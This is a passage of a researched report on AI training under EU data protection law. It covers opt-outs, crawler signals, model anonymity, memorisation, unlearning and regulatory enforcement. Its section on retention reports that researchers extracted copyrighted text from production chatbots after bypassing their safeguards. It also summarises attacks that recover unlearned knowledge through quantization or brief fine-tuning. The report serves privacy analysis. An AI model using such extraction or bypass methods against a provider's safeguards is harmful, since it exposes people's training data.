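When a person objects, the company can leave their data out of the next training dataset. The objection does not change the weights of models the company has already trained, and removing data from those weights is harder.

An objection also applies only to the company that receives it. If another company scraped the sister's page in 2019, her objection to the network doesn't affect that copy. She would have to find out which companies have copies and object to each one.

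The largest gap concerns people who appear in someone else's posts. The sister's objection would protect her brother by accident, because his story is in her post. But if a friend replied and named him, that comment would stay in the dataset unless the friend also objected. The brother could object himself, but the network would have to find him in a post that never names him. The Cologne court conceded that people in his position could not prevent the use of their data, but still allowed Meta's training.

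### How Meta's objection form changed

Meta says that from 22 May 2024 it sent more than two billion emails and in-app notifications about its new privacy policy, as Data Phoenix reported. The notification linked to an objection form. Meta said that users could reach the form in three clicks, and that it had few fields and suited people with a lower reading age. Critics such as Pesch still found the form well hidden. Both accounts could be true, because people who never opened the notification would not have seen the link.

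When Meta resumed its plan in April 2025, it promised to honour every objection (Fortune, 2025), including those it had already received (Decision Marketing, *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*). Under the new procedure, users could give reasons in a text field but did not have to, and they received a confirmation in the app or by email, as Hamburg's supervisory authority explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025). Meta had in effect given up its power under Article 21 to weigh each objection and reject some.

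Forbrukerrådet complained that Meta had set 27 May 2025 as a deadline for objections, although Article 21 allows them at any time. Meta's notices said that users could object at any time, and the form stayed open. But the Hamburg authority noted that a later objection would not affect training between 27 May and the day it arrived. Users who wanted none of their posts in the first training run therefore had about six weeks from Meta's announcement to object. *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025), published on the Icelandic government's website Ísland.is, urged people to object as soon as possible.

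The right to object at any time loses much of its value when the processing cannot be undone. Companies could partly restore that value by waiting longer between the notice and the first training run, as the EDPB recommends, or by publishing the date of each later run so that people know when an objection will take effect.

### Brazil's order against Meta

Meta changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train AI on content Brazilians had made public on its services. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop the training or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*.

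*Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the ANPD's reasons. The ANPD doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest at all, because public posts and photos can reveal sensitive facts such as someone's politics or religion. It also thought that people who had posted to keep in touch with family and friends, often long before the policy changed, could not have expected AI training. It found, too, that Meta had not shown how the training served the best interests of children, as Brazilian law requires.

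Meta told its European users about the change by email and in the app, while Brazilians could learn of it only by visiting Meta's privacy policy page. Brazilians then had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The ANPD called these "excessive and unjustified obstacles" to opting out, Fortune (2024) reported.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the agency kept the suspension in place because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or showing that any of them were in effect. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta had submitted a plan with these terms:

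- Meta would notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before the new processing began.
- It would link to an objection form that took fewer clicks to reach and was also open to people without an account.
- It would replace identifying details with codes before pretraining and guard against attempts to reverse this.
- It would not train on the data of anyone under 18.

Meta also agreed to rewrite its privacy notice and the banners on its privacy page, according to Digital Policy Alert. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that the first notices went out on 3 September.

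Counting the steps to a form is a better test than asking whether a company offers an opt-out, since almost any company can say it does. The form for people without accounts also helps someone like the brother, though he would still have to learn about the training and describe a post he may never have seen. But the ANPD left its more basic objections open. It postponed the question of legitimate interest to its main inspection, and a notice in 2024 doesn't change what people expected when they posted years earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that it was unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before the suspension, and what would happen to those data if so.

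### The defaults of chatbots

Conversations with chatbots are often more revealing than public posts, and most providers train on them unless the user opts out. For the Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined six American companies' privacy policies, the subsidiary policies linked from them and in-product help pages, 28 documents in all. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

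| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps some chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently, from a notice in the product | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

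Google's entry is unclear because King and colleagues list it as offering an opt-out in their comparison but write elsewhere that neither Google nor Meta offers a clear way to opt out. The retention column also understates what some companies keep, since every provider appeared to retain at least some chats for safety investigations or quality checks.

The study describes what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. The policies date from May 2025, apart from Anthropic's change later that year, and companies revise these documents often. Before its change, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. It is also the hardest company to classify, because its pop-up made existing users choose, whereas ChatGPT users who never open their settings are included by default.

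Businesses get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, excludes organisations' data from training unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get by default a protection that consumers have to look for. The business default also weakens the argument that providers cannot build good models without including people's data by default, since they already build them without most of their business customers' data.

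Wording can also pressure people. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes switching it off sound selfish. King and colleagues see this as an attempt to make users feel guilty. A neutral label for the same setting would be "Use my chats for training".

Several providers offer narrower choices. OpenAI and Google have temporary chats, which they do not use for training and delete after 30 and 3 days respectively. These suit people who want to keep one conversation private, but only if they think of it beforehand, which someone asking for advice about a depressed brother probably won't. Microsoft said that it did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Google said that it trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in.

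### How many people refuse

There are few good measurements of how many people refuse to let their data be used for AI training. The most relevant survey comes from an interested party, noyb, which had threatened to sue Meta over its AI training. noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to question 1,000 Meta users in Germany and published the results in *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, and 27% had never heard of the plan. Among Instagram users, 40% remembered seeing the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

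The 7% figure does not mean that 93% were opposed, because people who do not actively want something may still not mind it. Some people will have seen the notice in April and forgotten it by the time of the survey. noyb gives two figures for those who had heard of the plan, 73% in one place and "almost two thirds" in another. It extended the German results to all of Meta's users in the EU, which assumes that Germans are typical. Its account does not include the number of respondents who had objected.

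Even so, the survey supplies one of the two numbers needed to estimate what an opt-out achieves:

share of people removed = share who see the notice × share of those who act on it

Suppose that 40% of users see the notice, as the survey suggests, and that a hypothetical 10% of those object. The opt-out then removes 4% of users (0.40 × 0.10), and the company trains on data from the other 96%. A better form can raise the objection rate, but the opt-out can't remove more than the 40% who see the notice. If the company can't match some requests to an account, the share removed falls further.

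The amount of data the company can use depends heavily on the default. If it asked for consent instead, and 40% of users saw the request and 7% of those agreed, in line with the survey, it could train on the data of about 3% of users (0.40 × 0.07). Under the opt-out rule it gets the data of 96%, even though users' opinions are the same. Neither percentage is strong evidence of what people want, because most of them never answered.

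If the network made every user choose at the next login, nearly everyone would see the question, and their answers would determine whether the company could use their data. This is the strongest argument for a compulsory choice with no preselected answer. Answering would take users a few seconds, and the company would probably lose a great deal of data.

People who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample of users. In the noyb survey, 48% of people over 60 remembered Meta telling them about the training, but only 21% of those aged 16 to 30 did. If 10% of those who remembered objected, and no one else did, the opt-out would remove 4.8% of the older users and 2.1% of the younger ones. The share of text removed may also differ from the share of people, since one prolific writer can post as much as a hundred quiet users.

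Better evidence on defaults comes from website owners. In October 2026, Lawenda collected the signals against AI training on 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). Some hosting platforms refuse AI training on their customers' sites by default, and between 60% and 95% of the sites on those platforms carried the refusal. Where customers had to turn the refusal on themselves, at most 2.1% did.

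The platforms have different customers, and a shop owner may want to appear in AI products, so the comparison isn't an experiment. But such differences don't easily explain a gap of roughly thirty times. The gap also fits long-standing findings about defaults in areas such as organ donation and pensions.

### What website owners can refuse

These platforms usually set the signal in the site's robots.txt file, which can give each crawler separate instructions by name. The method dates from 1994, when site owners wanted to keep early search crawlers away from some pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. The file is a request and does not block crawlers.

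AI companies give their crawlers separate names for separate jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, while its OAI-SearchBot finds pages to cite in answers. A site can therefore refuse training and still appear in AI search, which is a simple, machine-readable purpose limit. It works only if the company keeps the two uses apart. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed replacement for robots.txt, points out that the site also cannot verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

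*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) was the first large study of these refusals. It examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets and traced the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service back to 2016. The share of text in the datasets that came from sites fully barring at least one of the tracked crawlers rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest and most important sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, led by news sites.

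Nearly all of that text was already in the datasets when the refusals appeared. The developers had built them from crawls that ended between April 2019 and June 2023, and refusals rose sharply after GPTBot and Google's equivalent were introduced later in 2023. The refusals could therefore affect only later crawls. Longpre and colleagues also found that robots.txt files and terms of service often contradicted each other, and that most crawlers ignored the terms.

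Refusals are now common on popular sites and rare elsewhere. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. On the five national lists that Lawenda studied, between 0.7% and 3.8% of sites refused AI training. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 young software and finance companies and found that 82% named no AI crawler. These companies want customers to find them, and Mehri and colleagues run a business that measures visibility in AI answers, so we can learn little about blogs or forums from this sample.

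Estimates based on lists of websites can also understate how many sites refuse AI training. Lawenda took most of his sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use, and sites that block its crawler rarely appear there. In a random sample he drew from the official register of Slovak domains, 4.3% of sites refused AI training, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list.

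Many opt-outs are incomplete. Depending on the country, only 18% to 53% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. If a site blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler, any developer can still get its pages from Common Crawl's archive.

The refusal often comes from someone other than the site owner. A single e-commerce platform, Shoptet, produced 78% of the refusals on the Czech list. Without those refusals, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", because the platform sends the signal on its customers' behalf and most customers don't change it.

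People who write on other people's sites have even less influence. The network controls the robots.txt file for the sister's page, so it can keep rival scrapers out while training its own chatbot on her post. The file has no entry for an individual author or for a brother who appears in the text. Liu and Savage (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many did not know enough to use the file or could not change it on the sites where they showed their work.

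### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obeyed the robots.txt file of a busy Duke University website in early 2025. They tightened the file every two weeks, starting with almost no restrictions, then asking crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then limiting which pages they could fetch, and finally banning them from the whole site. Eight search-related crawlers were exempt from the last two rules. The researchers measured what share of each crawler's requests followed each rule.

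Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. On average, crawlers followed the delay in 62% of cases, the page limit in 31% and the full ban in 26%. Under the full ban, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetched nothing except the robots.txt file, as the rule requires. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, which had never promised to obey, complied in about 3% of its requests. Applebot complied in 4%, despite Apple's promise.

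Some of these failures may not be deliberate. A third of the crawlers never looked at the file during the full ban, and some may check it so rarely that they missed a rule lasting two weeks. Impostors also use the names of well-known crawlers. The test covered one university's site in early 2025, and the crawlers may behave differently now. The results still tentatively suggest that a robots.txt ban stops the best-known AI companies' training crawlers but does little against scrapers that hide who they are. Stopping those scrapers requires a service that actively blocks them, which many small sites do not have.

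The CNIL, France's data protection authority, counts ignoring a site's opt-out against a scraper's claim to a legitimate interest. A separate rule in EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightholder has reserved this use, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. The copyright rule could help a woman who wrote a post, but not the brother she wrote about, because he owns no rights in her words.

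### The search for a better signal

robots.txt has no standard way to state what someone may do with a page after fetching it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, addressed this in 2025 with Content Signals, an extra line that states separate preferences for search, for AI answers and for training. Shoptet's default uses this line.

The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary and expected it to finish that year. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the last call for comments in September did not get the response the group had anticipated. IETF slides show that in November the group's chairs told members the last call had failed, moved the target to August 2026 and called that date uncertain too.

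The August 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) warns that it does not reflect consensus, and members were still circulating rival proposals that autumn. It has only two categories of use, training generative models and search. Where several people state conflicting preferences about the same page, the most restrictive one applies. If nobody has stated a preference, it is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson decline to choose a default for that case. They also leave each recipient free to decide whether to follow a preference.

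Most pages will be in the "unknown" category because most site owners have stated no preference. The label is accurate, but a developer can treat it as permission and a regulator can treat it as refusal. EU law may eventually settle part of this question. The European Commission consulted on a list of recognised signals for copyright reservations in December 2025, but Lawenda notes that it had published no list by October 2026.

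### Whether silence means agreement

Supporters of opt-outs reasonably argue that asking everyone for consent would interrupt millions of people who don't care, while those who do care can still refuse. An opt-out also costs the company little and keeps a wider range of writers and languages in the dataset than relying on volunteers would. The ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed rated notice about as highly as consent, which is some evidence that people don't see much difference between them.

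Critics of opt-outs usually reply that silence is not agreement, and under the GDPR it does not count as consent. A defender can answer that legitimate interest does not depend on agreement, and that the opt-out is only one safeguard in a balancing test the company has to pass anyway. This answer is sound, but a company that relies on it cannot then cite a low number of objections as evidence that its users are content. If 40% of users saw the notice and 4% objected, most of the other 96% have expressed no view.

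The same reasoning applies when a platform refuses AI training on its customers' behalf. Czech shop owners who never opened their settings did not make that choice themselves, just as Meta's silent users did not choose to accept training. It is more honest to treat a default as the company's own decision and to judge whether it suits the people it affects.

By this standard, training by default is easiest to defend for recent public posts, where users had clear notice and can refuse in a few clicks. It is hard to defend for private chatbot conversations, which providers could exclude until the user agrees, as several already do for business customers. Under either default, people like the brother still depend on the company's own filtering.

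## What can be done after a model has been trained

An objection made after training keeps a post out of the next dataset but does not change the finished model. A regulator's options for that model depend largely on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, running the model counts as processing that data, and the whole GDPR applies, including purpose limitation. If it doesn't, the people in the training data have no rights over the model, even if the developer used their data unlawfully.

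### The EDPB's test of anonymity

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's supervisory authority argued that language models hold no personal data, because they store weights that encode relations between fragments of words rather than records about people. On this view, people can complain about the training or about a chatbot's answers, but not about the model itself.

The EDPB declined to adopt this as a general rule. In its December 2024 opinion it held that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely, for every person in the training data:

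- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, an authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from it. What is reasonably likely depends on cost, time, technology and access. A model might therefore count as anonymous if only a company's own staff can use it, but not if its weights are published. Some models cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

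The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests looking at how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out, how it trained the model, and how well the model resisted known attacks. In one such attack, membership inference, someone tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from the developer's documents, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

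The test is strict mainly because it covers every person. It is not enough that a model has forgotten almost everybody.

### How much models retain

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5), which a model is very unlikely to reach on prose it has not memorised. Most of the books they tested were not memorised to nearly this degree.

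Commercial safeguards do not reliably prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 96% of the same book almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Newer models have replaced all four.

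Bestsellers are a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce the sister's post, because a bestseller's text appears on the web many times and hers appears once. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that occurs once. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that models can store at most about 3.6 bits per weight, or around 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. That is about 0.002 bits per token if the model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model was.

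In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. The Cologne court's assumption that one-off information is unlikely to reappear is probably right about most posts, but it would not satisfy a test that protects every person. A developer that trained a large model on ordinary web text without special precautions would find it very hard to show that the model is anonymous.

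### Training with differential privacy

The best-founded precaution is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of training depends very little on any one item. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single item. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To provide this protection, the developer caps how far any item can move the weights in one training step, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

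Google used this method for VaultGemma, a billion-weight language model released in September 2025. Its technical report gives ε as at most 2 and δ as about one in ten billion, and treats each run of 1,024 tokens as an item. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a given item was in the dataset by at most e², or about 7.4. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the sister's post was included could become at most 88% sure, and someone who started at 0.1% could reach at most about 0.7%. Google also prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data and found no detectable memorisation.

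Adding noise during training to protect privacy lowers a model's quality because the noise obscures useful patterns along with private ones. Developers need much larger batches of data and more computing power to compensate. By Google's own comparison, VaultGemma, which was trained this way, performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

The guarantee also covers each stretch of text, not each person. If five posts by different friends mentioned the brother's illness, the protection for all five together would weaken to an ε of 10. Because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, that is no practical guarantee. The protection works best for a story that appears only once. The EDPB considers differential privacy important but not conclusive evidence of anonymity. Differential privacy would make training on old posts safer, but it would not bring the training closer to the purpose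 for which the network collected them.

### If the training was unlawful

Suppose a regulator finds that the network had no legal basis for training on its old posts. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

1. The network runs the model itself, and the model retains personal data. If the authority orders the network to delete the data, it may not go on using them in the model either. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training taints the later use. If the network relies on legitimate interest to run its chatbot, the earlier breach counts against it in the balancing test.
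2. Another company runs the model, which retains personal data. That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. The riskier its use, the more thorough the check has to be. A declaration under the AI Act that a system complies with data protection law does not settle the matter.
3. The network makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect it. An authority can still punish the unlawful training.

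The EDPB applied this analysis only to training without a legal basis. It did not examine a developer that has a legal basis but uses the data for an incompatible purpose, which is the breach most likely to arise with an old archive. The Working Party regarded incompatible reuse as unlawful, so the same reasoning should apply, but a developer could dispute this.

Accepting anonymisation as a remedy is generous to developers. A developer could train on data it had no right to use, remove the traces and keep a better model. The argument for accepting it is that data protection law protects people through their data, and a model that reveals nothing about a person poses no further risk to them. This is right about confidentiality, but purpose limitation also restricts how data is used, and the developer has already used the data by the time it anonymises the model. Only a sanction on the training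 itself addresses that use.

Data protection authorities can fine the developer, suspend the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. They must choose a proportionate measure, considering the risk, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and the technical and financial cost, and they may accept retraining instead of erasure. The EDPB notes that Italian law bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

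### Deleting, retraining, filtering and unlearning

Deleting the dataset is the easiest remedy. It stops the developer from training another model on the data but does not change the existing model's weights. If that model memorised nothing about a person in the dataset, deletion may be all that person needs.

Retraining from scratch on a cleaned dataset is the only method certain to remove a text's influence. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours of processor time, according to Meta's model card, so repeating the run would cost around $60 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A regulator is unlikely to order that for a single post, but developers regularly train new models, and an order to leave the data out of the next one would cost far less. The old model would stay in use in the meantime, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

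Output filters check a model's answer before the user sees it, but they can be crude. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to produce certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it, and it would not protect the sister's brother, because her post does not name him. The EDPB accepts filters as a safeguard but notes that they may not reduce the risk of direct extraction. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter.

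Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A typical method briefly trains the model in reverse to increase its prediction error on the text to be unlearned, while ordinary training on other text preserves its general ability. Developers and regulators are interested in unlearning because it takes a small fraction of the computation needed for full retraining.

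Researchers have repeatedly recovered what unlearning was supposed to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) stored the weights of unlearned models with less numerical precision, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. The likely reason is that these methods change each weight so little that rounding undoes the change. An operator could therefore reverse the removal without intending to.

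Deliberate attacks can also recover information that a model was meant to unlearn. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that one leading method had suppressed. That knowledge was spread over many documents, which probably makes it harder to remove than one post. The result still suggests that unlearning often hides information but leaves it in the weights. The EDPB's test covers extraction by anyone with reasonable means.

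In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made unlearning more robust by training a fresh or partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one. The copy learned the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting whatever was hidden in its weights. This was nearly as robust as full retraining and used 60–80% of the computing, a modest saving that would not make individual requests affordable.

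Filtering data before training works better than trying to remove material from a trained model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology before training models with about 7 billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to teach them the missing material, far more than models whose developers had tried to remove it after training. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. Developers should therefore remove health stories from the dataset before training, because removing them from a model later is expensive and may not work.

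### What authorities have ordered

Few authorities have gone beyond fines and deletion of the data. The cases below involve OpenAI, the social network X, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the photo storage app Ever, and Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers).

| Case | Breach found | Order | Effect on the data or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023–2026 | No legal basis identified before training; poor notices; unreported data breach; no age checks | Temporary ban, then a €15 million fine and an information campaign, both annulled | ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks; no order to change the model |
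| X, Ireland, 2024 | None, because X settled | Binding promise to the court | X deleted three months of European posts; the promise did not mention trained models |
| Clearview AI, four EU countries, 2022–2024 | No legal basis for collecting faces | About €96 million in fines and penalties; orders to delete | No reported payment or proof of deletion |
| Everalbum (Ever), US, 2021 | Misled users about facial recognition and deletion | Delete photos, face data and models | Company said it had already replaced the model |
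| WW and Kurbo, US, 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | $1.5 million penalty; delete data and models | Deletion extended to anything built with the data |

On 30 March 2023 Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, after a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April.

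The formal case took much longer and achieved less. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other breaches, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training the models behind ChatGPT. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision without considering whether the training had been lawful (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

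The court's reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of that country. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. Italy's authority, the Garante, opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and twenty days later Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches but kept those on breaches it considered complete. The court rejected this distinction and held that any case still awaiting a final decision had to move to Ireland.

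The ruling follows the EDPB's earlier advice and spares companies from parallel proceedings. It also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by setting up a subsidiary before the decision. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, notes that the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. The Garante's page for the decision, Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the text as only "temporarily removed".

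Ireland moved faster against X. In August 2024 its regulator asked the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, the first time a lead authority had used that urgent power. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). In September X made the promise permanent, and its lawyer told the court that it had already deleted the data (The Journal, 2024). X denied throughout that it had broken the law.

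X's promise covered the posts, but training on them had apparently begun. The Data Protection Commission (2024) quotes the judge as saying in August 2024 that the data was "now being used to train" Grok. The reported terms did not require X to retrain or withdraw any model already trained on the posts. In April 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into whether the training was lawful and transparent (Data Protection Commission, 2025). That inquiry could still lead to an order about the models.

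The clearest failure of enforcement involves Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photos to build a search engine that identifies strangers from their faces. Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed the order to stop collecting data and delete what it held. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria, saying it had ignored the European authorities' decisions. Fines have little force against companies with no European assets to seize, and many scrapers have none.

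The FTC has gone furthest in ordering companies to destroy models. Everalbum, which ran the Ever app, told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on, but for most users it was on by default. The company also kept photos from deactivated accounts, and it combined users' faces with public datasets to train software that it sold to other businesses. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the face measurements taken without consent, and every model it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A year later, a settlement required WW and Kurbo to destroy any models derived from children's data.

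Under the European approach, what happens to a model depends mainly on what it contains. The FTC looked instead at how Everalbum had obtained its training data, so it did not need to prove that the software had memorised anyone's face. The FTC's approach suits purpose limitation better because it takes away the benefit of the forbidden use. The orders were easier to make than they would be for a general-purpose model, since they concerned narrow products built largely on data from the company's own users. Everalbum had also closed the Ever app before the order, and said that its newest facial recognition model did not use Ever users' data.

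### Whether late enforcement deters anyone

A developer deciding whether to train on doubtful data will consider how likely a sanction is, how large it would be, and when it would have to pay. By September 2026 the Irish regulator had fined companies in all fields about €4.5 billion and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines are not due until a court confirms them, so most of the rest is delayed and may still be collected. But the delay helps a company that can earn money from the model in the meantime. Courts also annul fines: Luxembourg's administrative court struck down a €746 million fine on Amazon in the same month as the OpenAI ruling, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules.

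Developers replace AI models faster than courts decide cases about them. OpenAI had replaced the models behind the first version of ChatGPT long before the Rome court ruled, so a 2026 order to delete them would have had little effect on the company. An effective order would have to cover later models trained on the same data. Authorities could enforce it only if developers kept records of which datasets they used to train each model.

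Deleting a current model would certainly deter developers, but the threat is hard to believe. An authority would have to justify withdrawing a service that millions of people use over posts that made almost no difference to the model, and the proportionality test would probably prevent this. A less severe penalty would be more credible, such as barring the developer from releasing its next model until it had removed the unlawful data.

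X's record suggests that promises limited to past data do little to change a company's habits. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on a report by Politico. The data differed from the posts in the 2024 case, but the regulator again stepped in after training had started.

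Intervention before training has worked better. Meta delayed its European training by almost a year and improved its safeguards after Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected. The regulator also persuaded several companies not to train on private messages. These companies may have listened partly because they could have faced formal sanctions, so weak fines could eventually undermine early talks too. The talks are voluntary, so they also depend on companies bringing the regulator their plans.

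Late enforcement therefore deters companies that need the European market and expect a regulator to block a launch. It does much less to deter companies that can pay a fine years later from the model's profits, and almost nothing to deter a scraper with no European office. Such a scraper has no reason to announce its plans, and regulators may not learn that it copied the sister's post until the model is on sale.

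## Limiting the purposes of the model itself

The GDPR does not cover anonymous models, so a developer can sell one or merge it into another product, even for a purpose that the people in the training data would have refused. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2025) proposes closing this gap by requiring developers to state a model's purpose before training it. That purpose would then bind everyone who uses the model.

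### The stage outside the GDPR

*KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) divides a model's life into three stages. In the first, a developer collects data and trains the model. In the second, someone stores, copies, sells or modifies the trained model. In the third, someone applies it to a particular person. The GDPR covers the first stage if the training data are personal, and the third because a prediction about an identifiable person is personal data. It covers the second stage only if the model still contains personal data.

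In one of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's examples, a social network trains a model on data from 1,000 users to predict who drinks too much, so it can show them information about preventing addiction. An employer later obtains the model and applies it to someone outside that group. She had no say in the training because her data were not used, and the 1,000 users have no rights over what the employer does. They conclude that individual rights cannot solve this problem and that a public body has to decide which uses are acceptable.

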